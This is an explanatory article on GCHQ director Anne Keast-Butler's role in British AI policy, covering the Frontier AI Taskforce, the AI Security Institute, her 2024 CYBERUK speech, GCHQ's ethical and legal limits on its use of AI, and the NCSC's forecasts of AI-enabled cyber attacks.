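# Anne Keast-Butler, Director of GCHQ, on AI and national security

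## Her career, GCHQ and Britain's frontier AI safety bodies

Anne Keast-Butler is the director of GCHQ (Government Communications Headquarters), the British agency for signals intelligence and cyber security. She took up the post in May 2023 and still held it in December 2026. Her views on artificial intelligence matter largely because of GCHQ's work. Its staff use AI to collect and analyse foreign communications, and they defend British networks against attackers who also have it. In 2023 she joined the advisory board of the government team set up to test the most capable AI models. The British press calls the heads of GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 "spy chiefs", but the December 2026 headlines about a spy chief and AI refer to Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service.

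### Career

Keast-Butler began studying mathematics at Merton College, Oxford, in 1988. In Merton College's *Ms Anne Keast-Butler appointed as Honorary Fellow*, she said that as director she sees the kind of theory she studied there applied to hard problems of national security.

She has spent most of her thirty years in the field at MI5, the domestic security service. According to Merton College's *Ms Anne Keast-Butler*, she held several operational posts there, led GCHQ's work against terrorism and organised crime during a two-year secondment, and helped to launch the National Cyber Security Programme while working in Whitehall. Back at MI5, she ran strategy and then, as Deputy Director General, all operational, investigative and protective security work, including the response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The government announced her move to GCHQ on 11 April 2023. She succeeded Sir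 Jeremy Fleming, becoming the seventeenth director and the first woman in the job. None of her earlier posts was in AI, though her work on the cyber security programme came closest.

### GCHQ and the NCSC

GCHQ is the largest of Britain's spy agencies, as CyberScoop noted in 2026. It gathers signals intelligence, which is intelligence from communications and other electronic signals. Its other job is defence, which falls mainly to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises and protects the public, businesses and government.

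GCHQ's intelligence and defensive work draw on the same knowledge. A flaw in widely used software could give the intelligence side a way into a target's communications, while the NCSC would want it fixed. An AI system that finds such flaws quickly matters to both. The public sees far more of the defensive work because the NCSC publishes advice and assessments, while the intelligence side operates in secret.

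### The Frontier AI Taskforce

On the public record, Keast-Butler's connection with AI policy begins four months into her job as Director. In April 2023 the government had announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, a small team to study the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Ministers gave it an initial £100 million and modelled it on the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June. On 7 September the team was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. "Frontier AI" is the usual term for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

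In a progress report published the same day, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its mission as building "an AI research team that can evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". It reasoned that a system approaching human ability at writing software could make cyber attacks worse, and that one that becomes good at modelling biology could do the same for biological threats. The state needed its own testers to measure how capable each model was, because developers who did all the testing would be "marking their own homework". In June 2023 the responsible department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, employed only one researcher with experience of frontier AI. By September Hogarth had about ten, and Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised his team deep access to their models.

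The Taskforce's first advisory board had seven members. Two were AI researchers. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and Paul Christiano, co-founder of the Alignment Research Center, had run the OpenAI team that worked on making language models do what people intend. Three came from the national security side of government: Keast-Butler; Matt Collins, the Deputy National Security Adviser for intelligence, defence and security; and Alex van Someren, the Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security and a former venture capitalist. Helen Stokes-Lampard, a general practitioner who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, represented the front-line uses of AI. The vice chair was Matt Clifford, co-founder of Entrepreneur First and the Prime Minister's joint representative for the AI Safety Summit that autumn. The Taskforce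 introduced Keast-Butler by citing her office and her record against terrorists, cyber-criminals and "malign foreign powers", but no work on AI.

The stated reason for the mix was that "a number of risks from frontier systems touch areas of national security". Hogarth gave a fuller explanation five days later to a House of Lords inquiry. He said in evidence, in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023), that the frontier of AI had moved from universities to private companies. Those companies had been trying to work out what their software meant for national security without contact with the officials who had "devoted their lives" to stopping cyber and biological attacks. The Taskforce was to bring the two groups together. He thought it was the first time that Bengio, Christiano, Keast-Butler and Collins had sat on an advisory board together.

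Baroness Harding of Winscombe objected that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She pointed out that Mary Warnock, whose report prepared the way for Britain's law on human embryology, was a philosopher and not a biologist. She also said that £100 million would pay for many AI researchers, but doubted that they could build guardrails alone. Hogarth asked for patience, saying that he was eleven weeks in, that more members would follow, and that Stokes-Lampard already brought a view from outside security and AI. But he defended starting with security because people at the frontier were already pointing to cyber and biological risks, and said other areas would follow in parallel. To show why this mattered to ordinary people, he cited WannaCry, the ransomware attack that did £90 million of damage and disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts.

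Neil Lawrence, professor of machine learning at Cambridge, accepted that security was a live issue but wondered why the work was not based in the Ministry of Defence, as a comparable American task force was based in the Pentagon. He also wanted Britain to work on the question with its partners in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, though he suspected that much of this was already happening. A group he had convened to suggest projects to the Taskforce produced no defence ideas because people in that field are hard to reach. That difficulty is a fair argument for including someone like Keast-Butler in the discussions, regardless of what she then said in them.

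Little written evidence describes what a seat on the board involved. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer for the government on 28 September, Viscount Camrose (2023) said the board would "help to guide the Taskforce's work in conducting safety research" before the summit. Formal authority lay outside the board. The Taskforce belonged to the science department, whose permanent secretary answered for the money and whose ministers answered to Parliament, and Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. In October 2023 an MP asked for the terms of reference of the Taskforce and of the AI Council, an older advisory body. In *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, the minister, Paul Scully (2023), described the Council's terms but gave none for the Taskforce.

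Keast-Butler was still on the board in May 2024. Hogarth named her in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) and thanked the whole board for its support over the past year, but did not describe any advice. No minutes, agendas or written recommendations from her or the board have come to light. Her membership therefore reflects her office and does not show what she thought of frontier AI in 2023.

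GCHQ's own part in the Taskforce is about as unclear as its director's. Hogarth told the peers that his team was combining AI researchers with government security experts, both in its daily work and on the board, but he did not say which agencies the experts came from. The partners the Taskforce listed were outside organisations, including ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests models for catastrophic risks, and Trail of Bits, a security company that was to study the overlap between frontier AI and cyber security.

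### The Bletchley summit and the AI Safety Institute

The AI Safety Summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where the codebreakers of GCHQ's wartime forerunner had worked. Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration on AI safety and agreed to an international review of the science on AI risk. Eleven countries and the leading developers also agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations.

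GCHQ's contribution is unclear. In October the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, had published an analysis of the risks of AI that included an assessment by what Hogarth called "the UK intelligence communities". GCHQ is part of that community, but Hogarth didn't credit any single agency. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the press release from the summit's second day, includes statements from twenty ministers, governments, company chiefs, academics and industry figures, but none from GCHQ or its director.

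The same announcement turned the Taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute. Hogarth stayed on as chair and the advisory board moved to the new institute, which made Keast-Butler one of its advisers. The institute's job was to test new models before and after release for harms ranging from bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme case of humanity losing control of AI.

In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to the Lords committee, technology secretary Michelle Donelan (2023) wrote that companies could run their own safety research, but only governments could run evaluations that touch national security. These evaluations "require very sensitive knowledge" and could expose a private firm to legal trouble. To judge whether a model would help a capable cyber attacker, for example, a tester has to know what such attackers already do, and agencies like GCHQ hold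 much of that knowledge. Donelan added that both safety and security were in scope, and that the institute was not a regulator.

### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

A year later, in November 2024, Pat McFadden, the Cabinet minister whose brief included national security, announced a Laboratory for AI Security Research to help Britain stay ahead in what he called "the new AI arms race". He presented it as an answer to Russian cyber warfare. Alliance News' *UK spies to counter Russian cyber warfare threat with AI security lab* lists GCHQ, the NCSC and Oxford University among the partners. The NCSC is GCHQ's public-facing arm, so listing both suggests that the wider agency also takes part.

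GCHQ is a documented partner in the laboratory, and Keast-Butler's own connection with it comes from running GCHQ. The NCSC also has its own senior staff working on AI security, including a technical director for security of AI research, whom Grant Powell interviewed for BCS, the British professional body for computing, and identified only as Kate.

### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

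On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) gave his reasons ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee. He wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing both open and closed models, regardless of where they came from. The institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

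That last line invites the criticism that the government had narrowed the institute's remit towards security, at the expense of everyday harms. The criticism is right about bias, which the government had listed in 2023, along with misinformation, among the risks the institute would explore. Donelan had also given techniques for finding bias in training data as an example of what the institute might produce. Harding had complained that the board had nobody to speak for such concerns, and a similar complaint now applied to the institute's stated purpose.

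Kyle replied that his department would address bias by other means. He cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on bias and discrimination, and the department's efforts on AI assurance, meaning ways to check that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. He also argued that the change matched what the public expects of such a body, and that Britain could not enjoy the benefits of AI without first reducing its dangers. But the institute's researchers have the access to test companies' models before release, and a scheme for fairness projects hardly replaces that.

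But the institute had leaned towards security well before it changed its name. Its first published tests, from April 2024, covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, the strength of models' safeguards, and autonomous systems, but not bias. Hogarth had defended this order of priorities to the Lords in 2023, and the renaming made it official. Kyle did not drop the more speculative danger of AI escaping human control. He cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, for the possibility that risks come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. Eight months later, Baroness Lloyd of Effra's written answer for the government, *AI Security Institute* (2025), still listed "risks from autonomous systems" among the institute's subjects.

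Kyle's letter is also the clearest official statement of how the institute and GCHQ are related. He wrote that the institute works with the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the national security community, and builds on the expertise of the NCSC, which he described as the national technical authority for cyber security, "including AI". The institute's experts also work with the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on the science of dual-use capabilities, which have both peaceful and harmful uses. Kyle did not mention Keast-Butler or the advisory board.

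By October 2026 the institute had more than a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026). Narayan also leads a newer AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, which the government set up to pursue growth and public sector reform. It is a different body from the similarly named one Keast-Butler advised.

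### MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre

The newest of these bodies, the AI Threat Assessment Centre, is part of MI5, her former employer. Sir Ken McCallum, MI5's director general, announced it in his annual threat update on 13 October 2026. It sits alongside similar, older centres for terrorism and threats from hostile states. McCallum said its job was to "separate the bluster from the realities", and he expected it to give ministers "a single version of the truth" where departments might otherwise offer competing views.

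GCHQ takes part in MI5's AI threat centre through the NCSC. Constantin (2026) reported in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* that the centre draws on experts from the NCSC, the AI Security Institute and the National Crime Agency. Khanna (2026) reported in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* that its assessments will be "all-source". All-source analysis combines every kind of intelligence available, which would normally include signals intelligence from GCHQ, but neither journalist mentioned a contribution from that side of the agency or a role for Keast-Butler.

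McCallum said that day that terrorists had already tried to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. The misuse that worried him most, which had not yet happened, was help with biological weapons. He also observed that humans have never had experience of "an actor which is smarter than we are". Khanna called him "Britain's senior-most spy", which a hurried reader could easily take to mean the head of GCHQ, but the warnings were McCallum's.

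## The CYBERUK speech of May 2024 and her statements to the end of 2025

On 14 May 2024, a year into the job, Keast-Butler gave the keynote speech at CYBERUK, the government's main cyber security conference. The event drew more than 2,000 people to Birmingham, according to the NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024). The speech is the main source for her views on AI before 2026, although most of it was about criminals, hostile states and resilience, and AI took up only a few paragraphs in the middle.

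### How she ranked the threats

Keast-Butler (2024) started her speech, *CYBERUK 2024*, with crime. She called ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, "the most acute and pervasive cyber threat" to British businesses and organisations. A week earlier, the National Crime Agency had named the Russian Dmitry Khoroshev as the leader of the ransomware group LockBit, and she cited this as proof that such people can't hide.

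Keast-Butler said Russia and Iran posed "immediate threats". She was worried that Russia, which had once only given hacking groups room to operate, was now "nurturing and inspiring" them and in some cases seemed to be coordinating physical attacks on the West. Iran's hackers were aggressive and getting better at espionage, she said, though they did not always use the most advanced methods.

Keast-Butler called China "the epoch-defining challenge". She ranked ransomware first for the harm it was doing to British organisations at the time, and China first for how much it could change over decades. That is why GCHQ did not spend the most on ransomware, even though it hurt British companies most.

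### Her argument about China

She said GCHQ now devoted "more resource to China than any other single mission". She gave no figure and did not say how GCHQ divided the effort between gathering intelligence and defence.

Her first reason was China's strength in cyberspace. China had built advanced capabilities of its own and could also draw on "a growing commercial ecosystem of hacking outfits and data brokers". Data brokers are firms that collect and sell personal information. A state that can hire hackers and buy data is not limited to what its own officers can do, and using middlemen may make an attack harder to trace. She cited the compromise of the Electoral Commission, which oversees British elections, as an example of Chinese activity that Britain had exposed.

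She then turned to technical standards, the shared specifications that let equipment from different makers work together. She said Beijing wanted to shape them in its own favour and to dominate the field within 10 to 15 years. She did not explain the danger, but whoever writes a standard for telecoms or AI influences how secure and private the products built on it will be.

The argument also had a political side. Keast-Butler took up a line from a speech Rishi Sunak had given in Warsaw three weeks earlier, in which he described Russia, Iran, North Korea and China as an "axis of authoritarian states" trying to reshape the world order.

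In the same passage, though, she said Britain wanted to engage with China "where it's mutually beneficial", and named climate change, safe trade and AI safety. She said it mattered that China had signed the declaration at Bletchley Park.

These positions are reasonably compatible when AI safety means preventing dangers that both governments want to avoid. Neither gains from a model that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon, and rivals can cooperate on that without trusting each other. Cooperation on cyber attacks is harder because tests for that risk draw on sensitive knowledge, which Britain is unlikely to share with a state it accuses of hacking its institutions. Work on AI safety also tends to produce common tests and definitions, which are a kind of standard, and she had just accused Beijing of trying to dominate standards. That could be a reason to include China in the work or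 to be wary of its involvement. Keast-Butler did not say where she would limit cooperation, and her remark about the declaration did not commit GCHQ to anything.

China has denied such accusations, according to a Reuters report of the speech carried by FBC News (2024). On the day of her speech, the Foreign Office summoned the Chinese ambassador over cyber attacks, reported espionage and bounties, and the embassy responded with its own condemnation, according to JURIST's *UK Foreign Office summons China ambassador over spying allegations* (2024).

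China had replied more fully in March 2024, when the British government publicly blamed hackers linked to the Chinese state for attacks on British democratic institutions. The Chinese embassy dismissed the claim as "completely unfounded" and described China as "a major victim of cyberattacks" (China Daily, *Chinese Embassy*, 2024). It also said that China had "never encouraged, supported or condoned cyberattacks" (James and Graham, 2024). The foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian called the affair "pure political manoeuvring" (BusinessLIVE, *China scolds US and UK about slanderous hacking allegations*, 2024).

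Keast-Butler offered no evidence that outsiders could check, and much of what GCHQ knows is secret. But American and British officials had backed the March accusations with criminal charges and sanctions. The Washington Examiner's *British GCHQ spy chief appeases China's aggression* (2026) made the opposite complaint, accusing her of going easy on Beijing in her 2026 lecture.

### Three aims for AI

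Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, was her clearest example of how fast technology was moving. She said it was advancing "at an exponential rate" and surprising even the people who led its development. She added that GCHQ was focused on three things.

One was to help ensure that "security and safety are hardwired into AI development". Security here means protecting an AI system from attackers, while safety means preventing the system itself from doing harm. GCHQ's expertise is mostly in security. The most visible work towards this aim is the NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published in November 2023, which are only advice. Richard Horne, who became head of the NCSC later in 2024, said in that year's review that too few organisations were following the centre's guidance and frameworks.

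GCHQ also wanted to understand how adversaries were using AI, or planned to use it. Most of her examples were crimes. Child sexual offenders were using it to create increasingly severe material, and fraudsters were using it to draft convincing phishing emails. Others were using it to improve ransomware, break into systems and spread disinformation, in a year when 64 countries were holding elections. She did not name a specific case or state, though the NCSC had published a detailed assessment of AI and cyber attacks that January. She also did not mention biological weapons or the loss of human control over AI, both of which the Frontier AI Taskforce and its successor had taken seriously while she advised them.

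She said that GCHQ was responding by using its intelligence to prevent "many millions of pounds of fraud" and by running cyber operations to remove child abuse material. She did not say how much of either involved AI.

The remaining aim was to make GCHQ better at its own job. Keast-Butler said in 2024 that its staff were already using AI "across all parts of the intelligence and security cycle" and to strengthen defences against cyber attack, but she did not describe any system or result. *Pioneering a New National Security*, a paper GCHQ published in February 2021 under her predecessor, is more concrete. Its examples of what AI "could" do include recognising malicious software from patterns of activity on a network, finding signs of grooming in chat rooms, following traffickers' money through long chains of payments, and detecting faked video.

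### What "responsible and ethical" means in practice

Keast-Butler said GCHQ used AI "in responsible and ethical ways" but did not elaborate. The 2021 paper explains what the agency meant by such words.

Its main rule is that people make the decisions. Software may gather information and flag what looks important, but an analyst reviews the results, and the software takes no action by itself. GCHQ calls this "augmented intelligence". It reasoned that AI was not yet good enough to make independent decisions about individuals, but allowed an exception for cyber defence, where a system may have to block an attack faster than anyone could approve the response.

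Other rules deal with error. Deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, often gives results that nobody can fully explain. GCHQ therefore said it would test whether a method was reliable, show users the margin of error, and treat any conclusion about a person as only one part of the evidence. It promised to plan for each system's whole life, because a program that was good at spotting malicious software a few years ago may miss today's. Staff can also consult an ethics counsellor, a post that has existed since 2014.

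The paper is now dated. When GCHQ wrote it, AI could handle only narrow, well-defined tasks, and the paper treated general intelligence as science fiction. A summary of ten thousand messages is much harder for an analyst to check than a single record flagged by a program, because the analyst can't see what the model left out. Human review is therefore a weaker safeguard for such summaries, even if GCHQ follows its rule exactly.

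By law, GCHQ may act only for national security, for the country's economic wellbeing, or to prevent or detect serious crime. To intercept communications, it needs a warrant that a Secretary of State has authorised and an independent judicial commissioner has approved. The interception must be necessary. It must also be proportionate, meaning that no less intrusive method would work and the benefit outweighs the loss of privacy. GCHQ says it applies these tests when it uses operational data to train or test AI software, and again when it runs the software on such data.

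Four bodies check GCHQ's conduct. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee looks at policy, spending and operations, a tribunal hears complaints of unlawful surveillance, and the Information Commissioner's Office covers data protection. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) oversees the day-to-day use of surveillance powers and audits GCHQ's judgements of necessity and proportionality. IPCO also oversees how GCHQ decides whether to use the vulnerabilities it finds in technology or have them fixed.

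In 2024, the year of the speech, IPCO was still working out how to oversee AI. In the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), the commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, described a new framework that inspectors now use to decide which AI systems fall within IPCO's remit. It covers tools that help staff apply for surveillance powers, analyse the data collected or manage its deletion, including AI features in ordinary office software. In spring 2025 IPCO added a tool, drawn up by its panel of technical advisers, for judging whether a use of AI is proportionate (IPCO, 2025).

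It is less certain whether IPCO has the means to do this well. In 2024 it handled more than 300,000 applications and warrants, most of them unrelated to GCHQ, and carried out 393 inspections across some 600 public authorities. Its budget for 2025/26 was £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before. Leveson listed the growing use of AI among the new demands on his staff, and warned that further cuts could mean fewer or less thorough inspections. Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* asked whether the technical panel, a small group chaired by the computer scientist Dame Muffy Calder, was a match for the intelligence agencies. Leveson did, however, find good compliance overall. The intelligence agencies reported more errors than in 2023, but none that he classed as serious.

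### The objection to AI analysis of bulk data

The main civil liberties objection concerns information about people under no suspicion. Intelligence agencies routinely use "bulk personal datasets", which are databases about large numbers of people. DLA Piper's *Changes to UK surveillance and communications law* (2024) gives electoral registers, telephone directories and travel data as examples. Analysts doing the searching themselves could look at only a small part of this material, but software can search all of it and connect one dataset with another.

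GCHQ acknowledged this worry in 2021, writing that some researchers feared a "chilling effect" on privacy, and that several AI systems together might intrude more than each did separately. It answered that staff weigh necessity and proportionality every time, and that IPCO can audit their reasoning. It also reported the view that AI protects privacy because analysts look at fewer people's data. How far that reassures people depends on when they think the intrusion happens. AI may well reduce it if it happens when an official reads a person's messages, but makes it worse if it happens when the state collects and analyses them.

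An article on about:intel welcomed the agency's openness but criticised its reasoning. It argued that GCHQ had treated bias mainly as a matter of ethics, where terms such as "fairness" are vague, even though human rights law already offers definitions of harm and a route to a remedy. GCHQ also seemed to read "necessary" too narrowly, as meaning only that it could not get the information in some other way. Under human rights law, a measure must be "necessary in a democratic society", and a tool could fail that test even if it were the only way to get the information.

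GCHQ's proportionality test answers part of this criticism, since it requires analysts to weigh the expected gain against the intrusion. But they do this case by case and mostly consider privacy, so they could miss effects on free speech or the combined effect of many systems that each passed the test.

Parliament has since relaxed some of the rules. Under the 2016 law, an agency needs a warrant to keep and examine a bulk personal dataset, issued by a minister and approved by a judicial commissioner, as MI5's *Bulk data* explains. The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* (2024) created a lighter regime for datasets where people "could have no, or only a low, reasonable expectation of privacy". That test applies to each dataset separately, but much of AI's value to an analyst lies in combining datasets, and several that reveal little on their own can together reveal a good deal about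 someone. IPCO oversees the new regime, and its AI framework does at least cover whether a tool increases the "scale, speed or depth" of an intrusion.

### The annual reviews of 2024 and 2025

Keast-Butler returned to AI briefly in her foreword to the NCSC's review for 2024. "In everything from AI to quantum computing, there are both opportunities and challenges," she wrote. She said that new technologies improve people's lives but also help malicious actors carry out more effective attacks, and that GCHQ had to prepare for a future in which these technologies were part of everyday life and of its own work. Pat McFadden, the minister responsible, gave a stronger warning in the same review, writing that criminals were already using AI to increase the volume and impact of their attacks.

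As an example of harm, she cited a ransomware attack on Synnovis, a health care provider, which disrupted thousands of procedures and appointments across six NHS trusts. She also praised the NCSC's part in protecting that summer's general election.

In its next review, published on 14 October 2025, the NCSC counted 204 nationally significant attacks in the year to August, up from 89 the year before, according to Insurance Times. Eighteen were "highly significant", up from 12. In her introduction, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, Keast-Butler called the attacks on Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Jaguar Land Rover a "stark reminder" that the threat was not "an abstract concept". Attackers stole the data of all 6.5 million Co-op members, and the attack on Marks & Spencer cost the company and its insurers more than £300 million, as HSToday's *Cyberattacks Increase Over 50% in Past Year, UK Security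 Agency Says* reported.

Those attacks bear out the first part of her 2024 ranking. The NCSC still called ransomware the most acute and pervasive threat. In RUSI's *Times Radio with John Pienaar* (2025), an interview on the day of the review, a speaker from the defence think tank said that cybercrime was having a bigger impact on Britain than China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The speaker also called the threat from states "ever present", above all in espionage, where a successful operation causes no visible disruption such as empty shelves.

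## The NCSC's forecasts of how AI changes cyber attacks

GCHQ's most detailed forecasts about AI come from analysts at the NCSC. Their assessments of January 2024, May 2025 and 2026 appeared while Keast-Butler led GCHQ, but they are institutional judgements rather than her personal forecasts.

### How the NCSC makes its forecasts

The analysts combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. This gives them evidence that outsiders lack, but also means outsiders can't retrace much of their reasoning. When Pat McFadden presented the 2025 assessment at that year's CYBERUK conference, he said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment", Tech Monitor reported.

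To show how likely they think something is, analysts across British intelligence use a probability yardstick, which ties seven phrases to ranges of probability. The government's guidance, *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), gives the ranges:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | about 25% to 35% |
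| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | about 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | about 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts use words instead of numbers because a figure such as 55% would look more precise than their evidence allows. But readers who don't know the yardstick can easily misread them. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski described a quiz in which people put numbers on such phrases. Their answers varied most for "realistic possibility", which British analysts use to mean slightly less than an even chance.

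The yardstick also implies that one or two of every ten events analysts call highly likely can be expected not to happen, so a single miss is only weak evidence that their forecasts are unreliable.

The guidance has a separate rating of high, moderate or low confidence for how sound the evidence behind a judgement is. The NCSC's 2024 and 2025 AI assessments don't include this rating, so a reader who sees that the analysts thought something highly likely can't tell how easily new evidence might change their minds.

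### The assessment of January 2024

The NCSC published its first forecast, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, on 24 January 2024, covering the next two years. Its main judgement was that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks. Attackers of every kind were already using AI to some degree. The NCSC expected AI to improve existing methods and thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025.

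The NCSC also expected some attackers to gain much more than others. A table in its assessment divides attackers into three classes and rates how much AI would help each with different parts of an attack. The four ratings, from lowest to highest, are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift".

One row covers social engineering, or manipulating people into giving away information or otherwise helping an attacker. Highly capable states get "uplift", and so does the middle group of less advanced states, companies that sell hacking services to governments, and organised criminals. Hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals and hacktivists with few skills get "significant uplift (from low base)".

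Novices gain the most because generative AI can write a convincing message without the spelling and translation mistakes that often expose a fraud. A well-funded intelligence service has less to gain because it can already hire people who write good English. The table describes the novices' uplift as "from low base", meaning that they improve but do not become the most dangerous attackers. The same table lists no uplift for novices in moving around inside a network after a break-in.

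The NCSC judged that AI would help attackers most with social engineering. It expected that finding new flaws in software would still depend on human experts in the near term, and that any limited gains would "highly likely" go to groups that were already capable. Few attackers had all the money, expertise and good training data needed for advanced uses of AI.

These forecasts assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", an advanced system that transforms society. The NCSC gave artificial general intelligence as an example. It said the assumption needed regular review because a breakthrough could change how attackers develop malicious software and zero-days, flaws that have no fix yet.

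The assessment also listed increases in the number, complexity and impact of cyber attacks as signs that attackers had learned to use AI well. This is a weak test, because attacks can also increase when more criminals start carrying them out or when relations between states get worse.

### The assessment of May 2025

The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published on 7 May 2025, changed the emphasis. It judged it highly likely that the most significant development would come from AI that helps people find and exploit flaws in software. It also replaced the earlier assumption of no breakthrough with a warning that "technical surprise is likely."

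The assessment is best known for predicting a "digital divide" between organisations that keep pace with attackers who use AI and a large proportion that are more vulnerable. The NCSC called this almost certain because it saw only a remote chance, 5% at most, that everyone would have AI for cyber defence by 2027.

The speed of attacks widens the divide. When a software company announces a flaw and issues a fix, attackers learn of the flaw too, and every customer who has not installed the fix is exposed. The time between disclosure and the first attacks had already shrunk to days, too short for an organisation that took a month to install updates. The NCSC was almost certain that AI would shorten it further.

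The NCSC was less sure about critical systems, seeing a realistic possibility that they would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, but only if defences lagged behind or did not change. It also covered a danger it had left out in 2024. Organisations were connecting AI systems to their data and equipment, which gave attackers new targets. It warned that developers rushing to release a leading model might put speed ahead of security.

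The NCSC judged that advanced attacks automated from start to finish were "unlikely to 2027". On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a chance of about one in four to one in three. Skilled people would have to stay involved, though they would almost certainly keep experimenting with automating parts of the work.

### The forecasts for 2028

Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, announced the next judgement in a lecture at RUSI on 17 June 2026. He said it was "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers would use AI to target known flaws in old technology in Britain's critical national infrastructure, such as power, water and health care.

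Reports of the lecture differ on whether the wording was "highly likely" or "likely". IT Pro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes the sentence with "highly likely". The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026) uses the same phrase, as did the government in a parliamentary answer on 8 July, according to EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The summary from the host, RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026), uses "likely" and adds that the attacks would be "at scale".

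On the yardstick, "likely" starts at 55% and "highly likely" at 80%. The words "at scale" in RUSI's summary also change the forecast, because a single attack would fulfil the version IT Pro quotes but not RUSI's. IT Pro's quotation is the better guide to what the NCSC predicted.

Horne also said that the NCSC had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it, and that it believed about 75% had links to states. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK Critical Infrastructure, NCSC Warns* (2026) gives the period as June 2025 to May 2026. So does Professional Security (2026), apart from a misprint in the year, and RUSI's summary also refers to the year to May. That is about four incidents a week, roughly three of them with suspected links to states. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks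 on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) is almost certainly wrong to place the incidents between January and May 2026 and to blame hostile states for all of them.

The lecture also changed how the NCSC talks about cyber security. In December 2024 Horne (2024) had called it "a team sport". He now called it a "contest" and said that organisations should measure their defences against their opponents. The Record pointed out that the NCSC had for years advised organisations to manage cyber security as a risk. The new language suits a threat from AI, because a defence that was good enough last year may fail once an attacker has better tools.

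In its Annual Review on 3 November 2026, the NCSC also forecast that someone was highly likely to use AI-powered malicious software in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. It considered it highly likely that China, Russia and other states would "routinely" use AI in cyber operations by then (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). It named China as the state best placed to use AI against infrastructure. A longer NCSC assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), covers current trends and projects them to 2028.

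The NCSC's press release, *Cyber chief* (2026), has a headline about Britain "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". The headline leaves out the 10% to 20% chance the analysts gave that their forecast was wrong.

### How the forecasts have fared

The central forecast of 2024 was right that attacks would increase, as the NCSC's incident counts for 2025 showed.

It is harder to show that AI caused the increase. Attackers were using it. An NCSC annual review, as summarised by the law firm blog Alston Privacy, described automated phishing campaigns and attacks with some automated stages. But the NCSC has not published an estimate of how many attacks would have failed, or never happened, without AI.

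The fall in nationally significant attacks in 2026 is poor evidence that the threat has eased, at least until the NCSC explains why its count doesn't match what Horne said in April. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant, against 204 the year before. In April 2026 Horne had said that his agency was still handling about four nationally significant incidents a week, according to Daily Maverick (2026), and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’* reported him as saying that the number was "fairly steady". At that rate the NCSC would have reached 80 by January. Horne's average may have included weeks before September 2025, or the NCSC may have changed what it counts.

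The NCSC's judgement that AI would improve old methods rather than create new ones has held up well. Most successful attacks in the 2026 review still relied on familiar weaknesses, and 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four well-known ways. In *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*, Woollacott (2026) quoted Horne as expecting an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, but "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". The NCSC likewise expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

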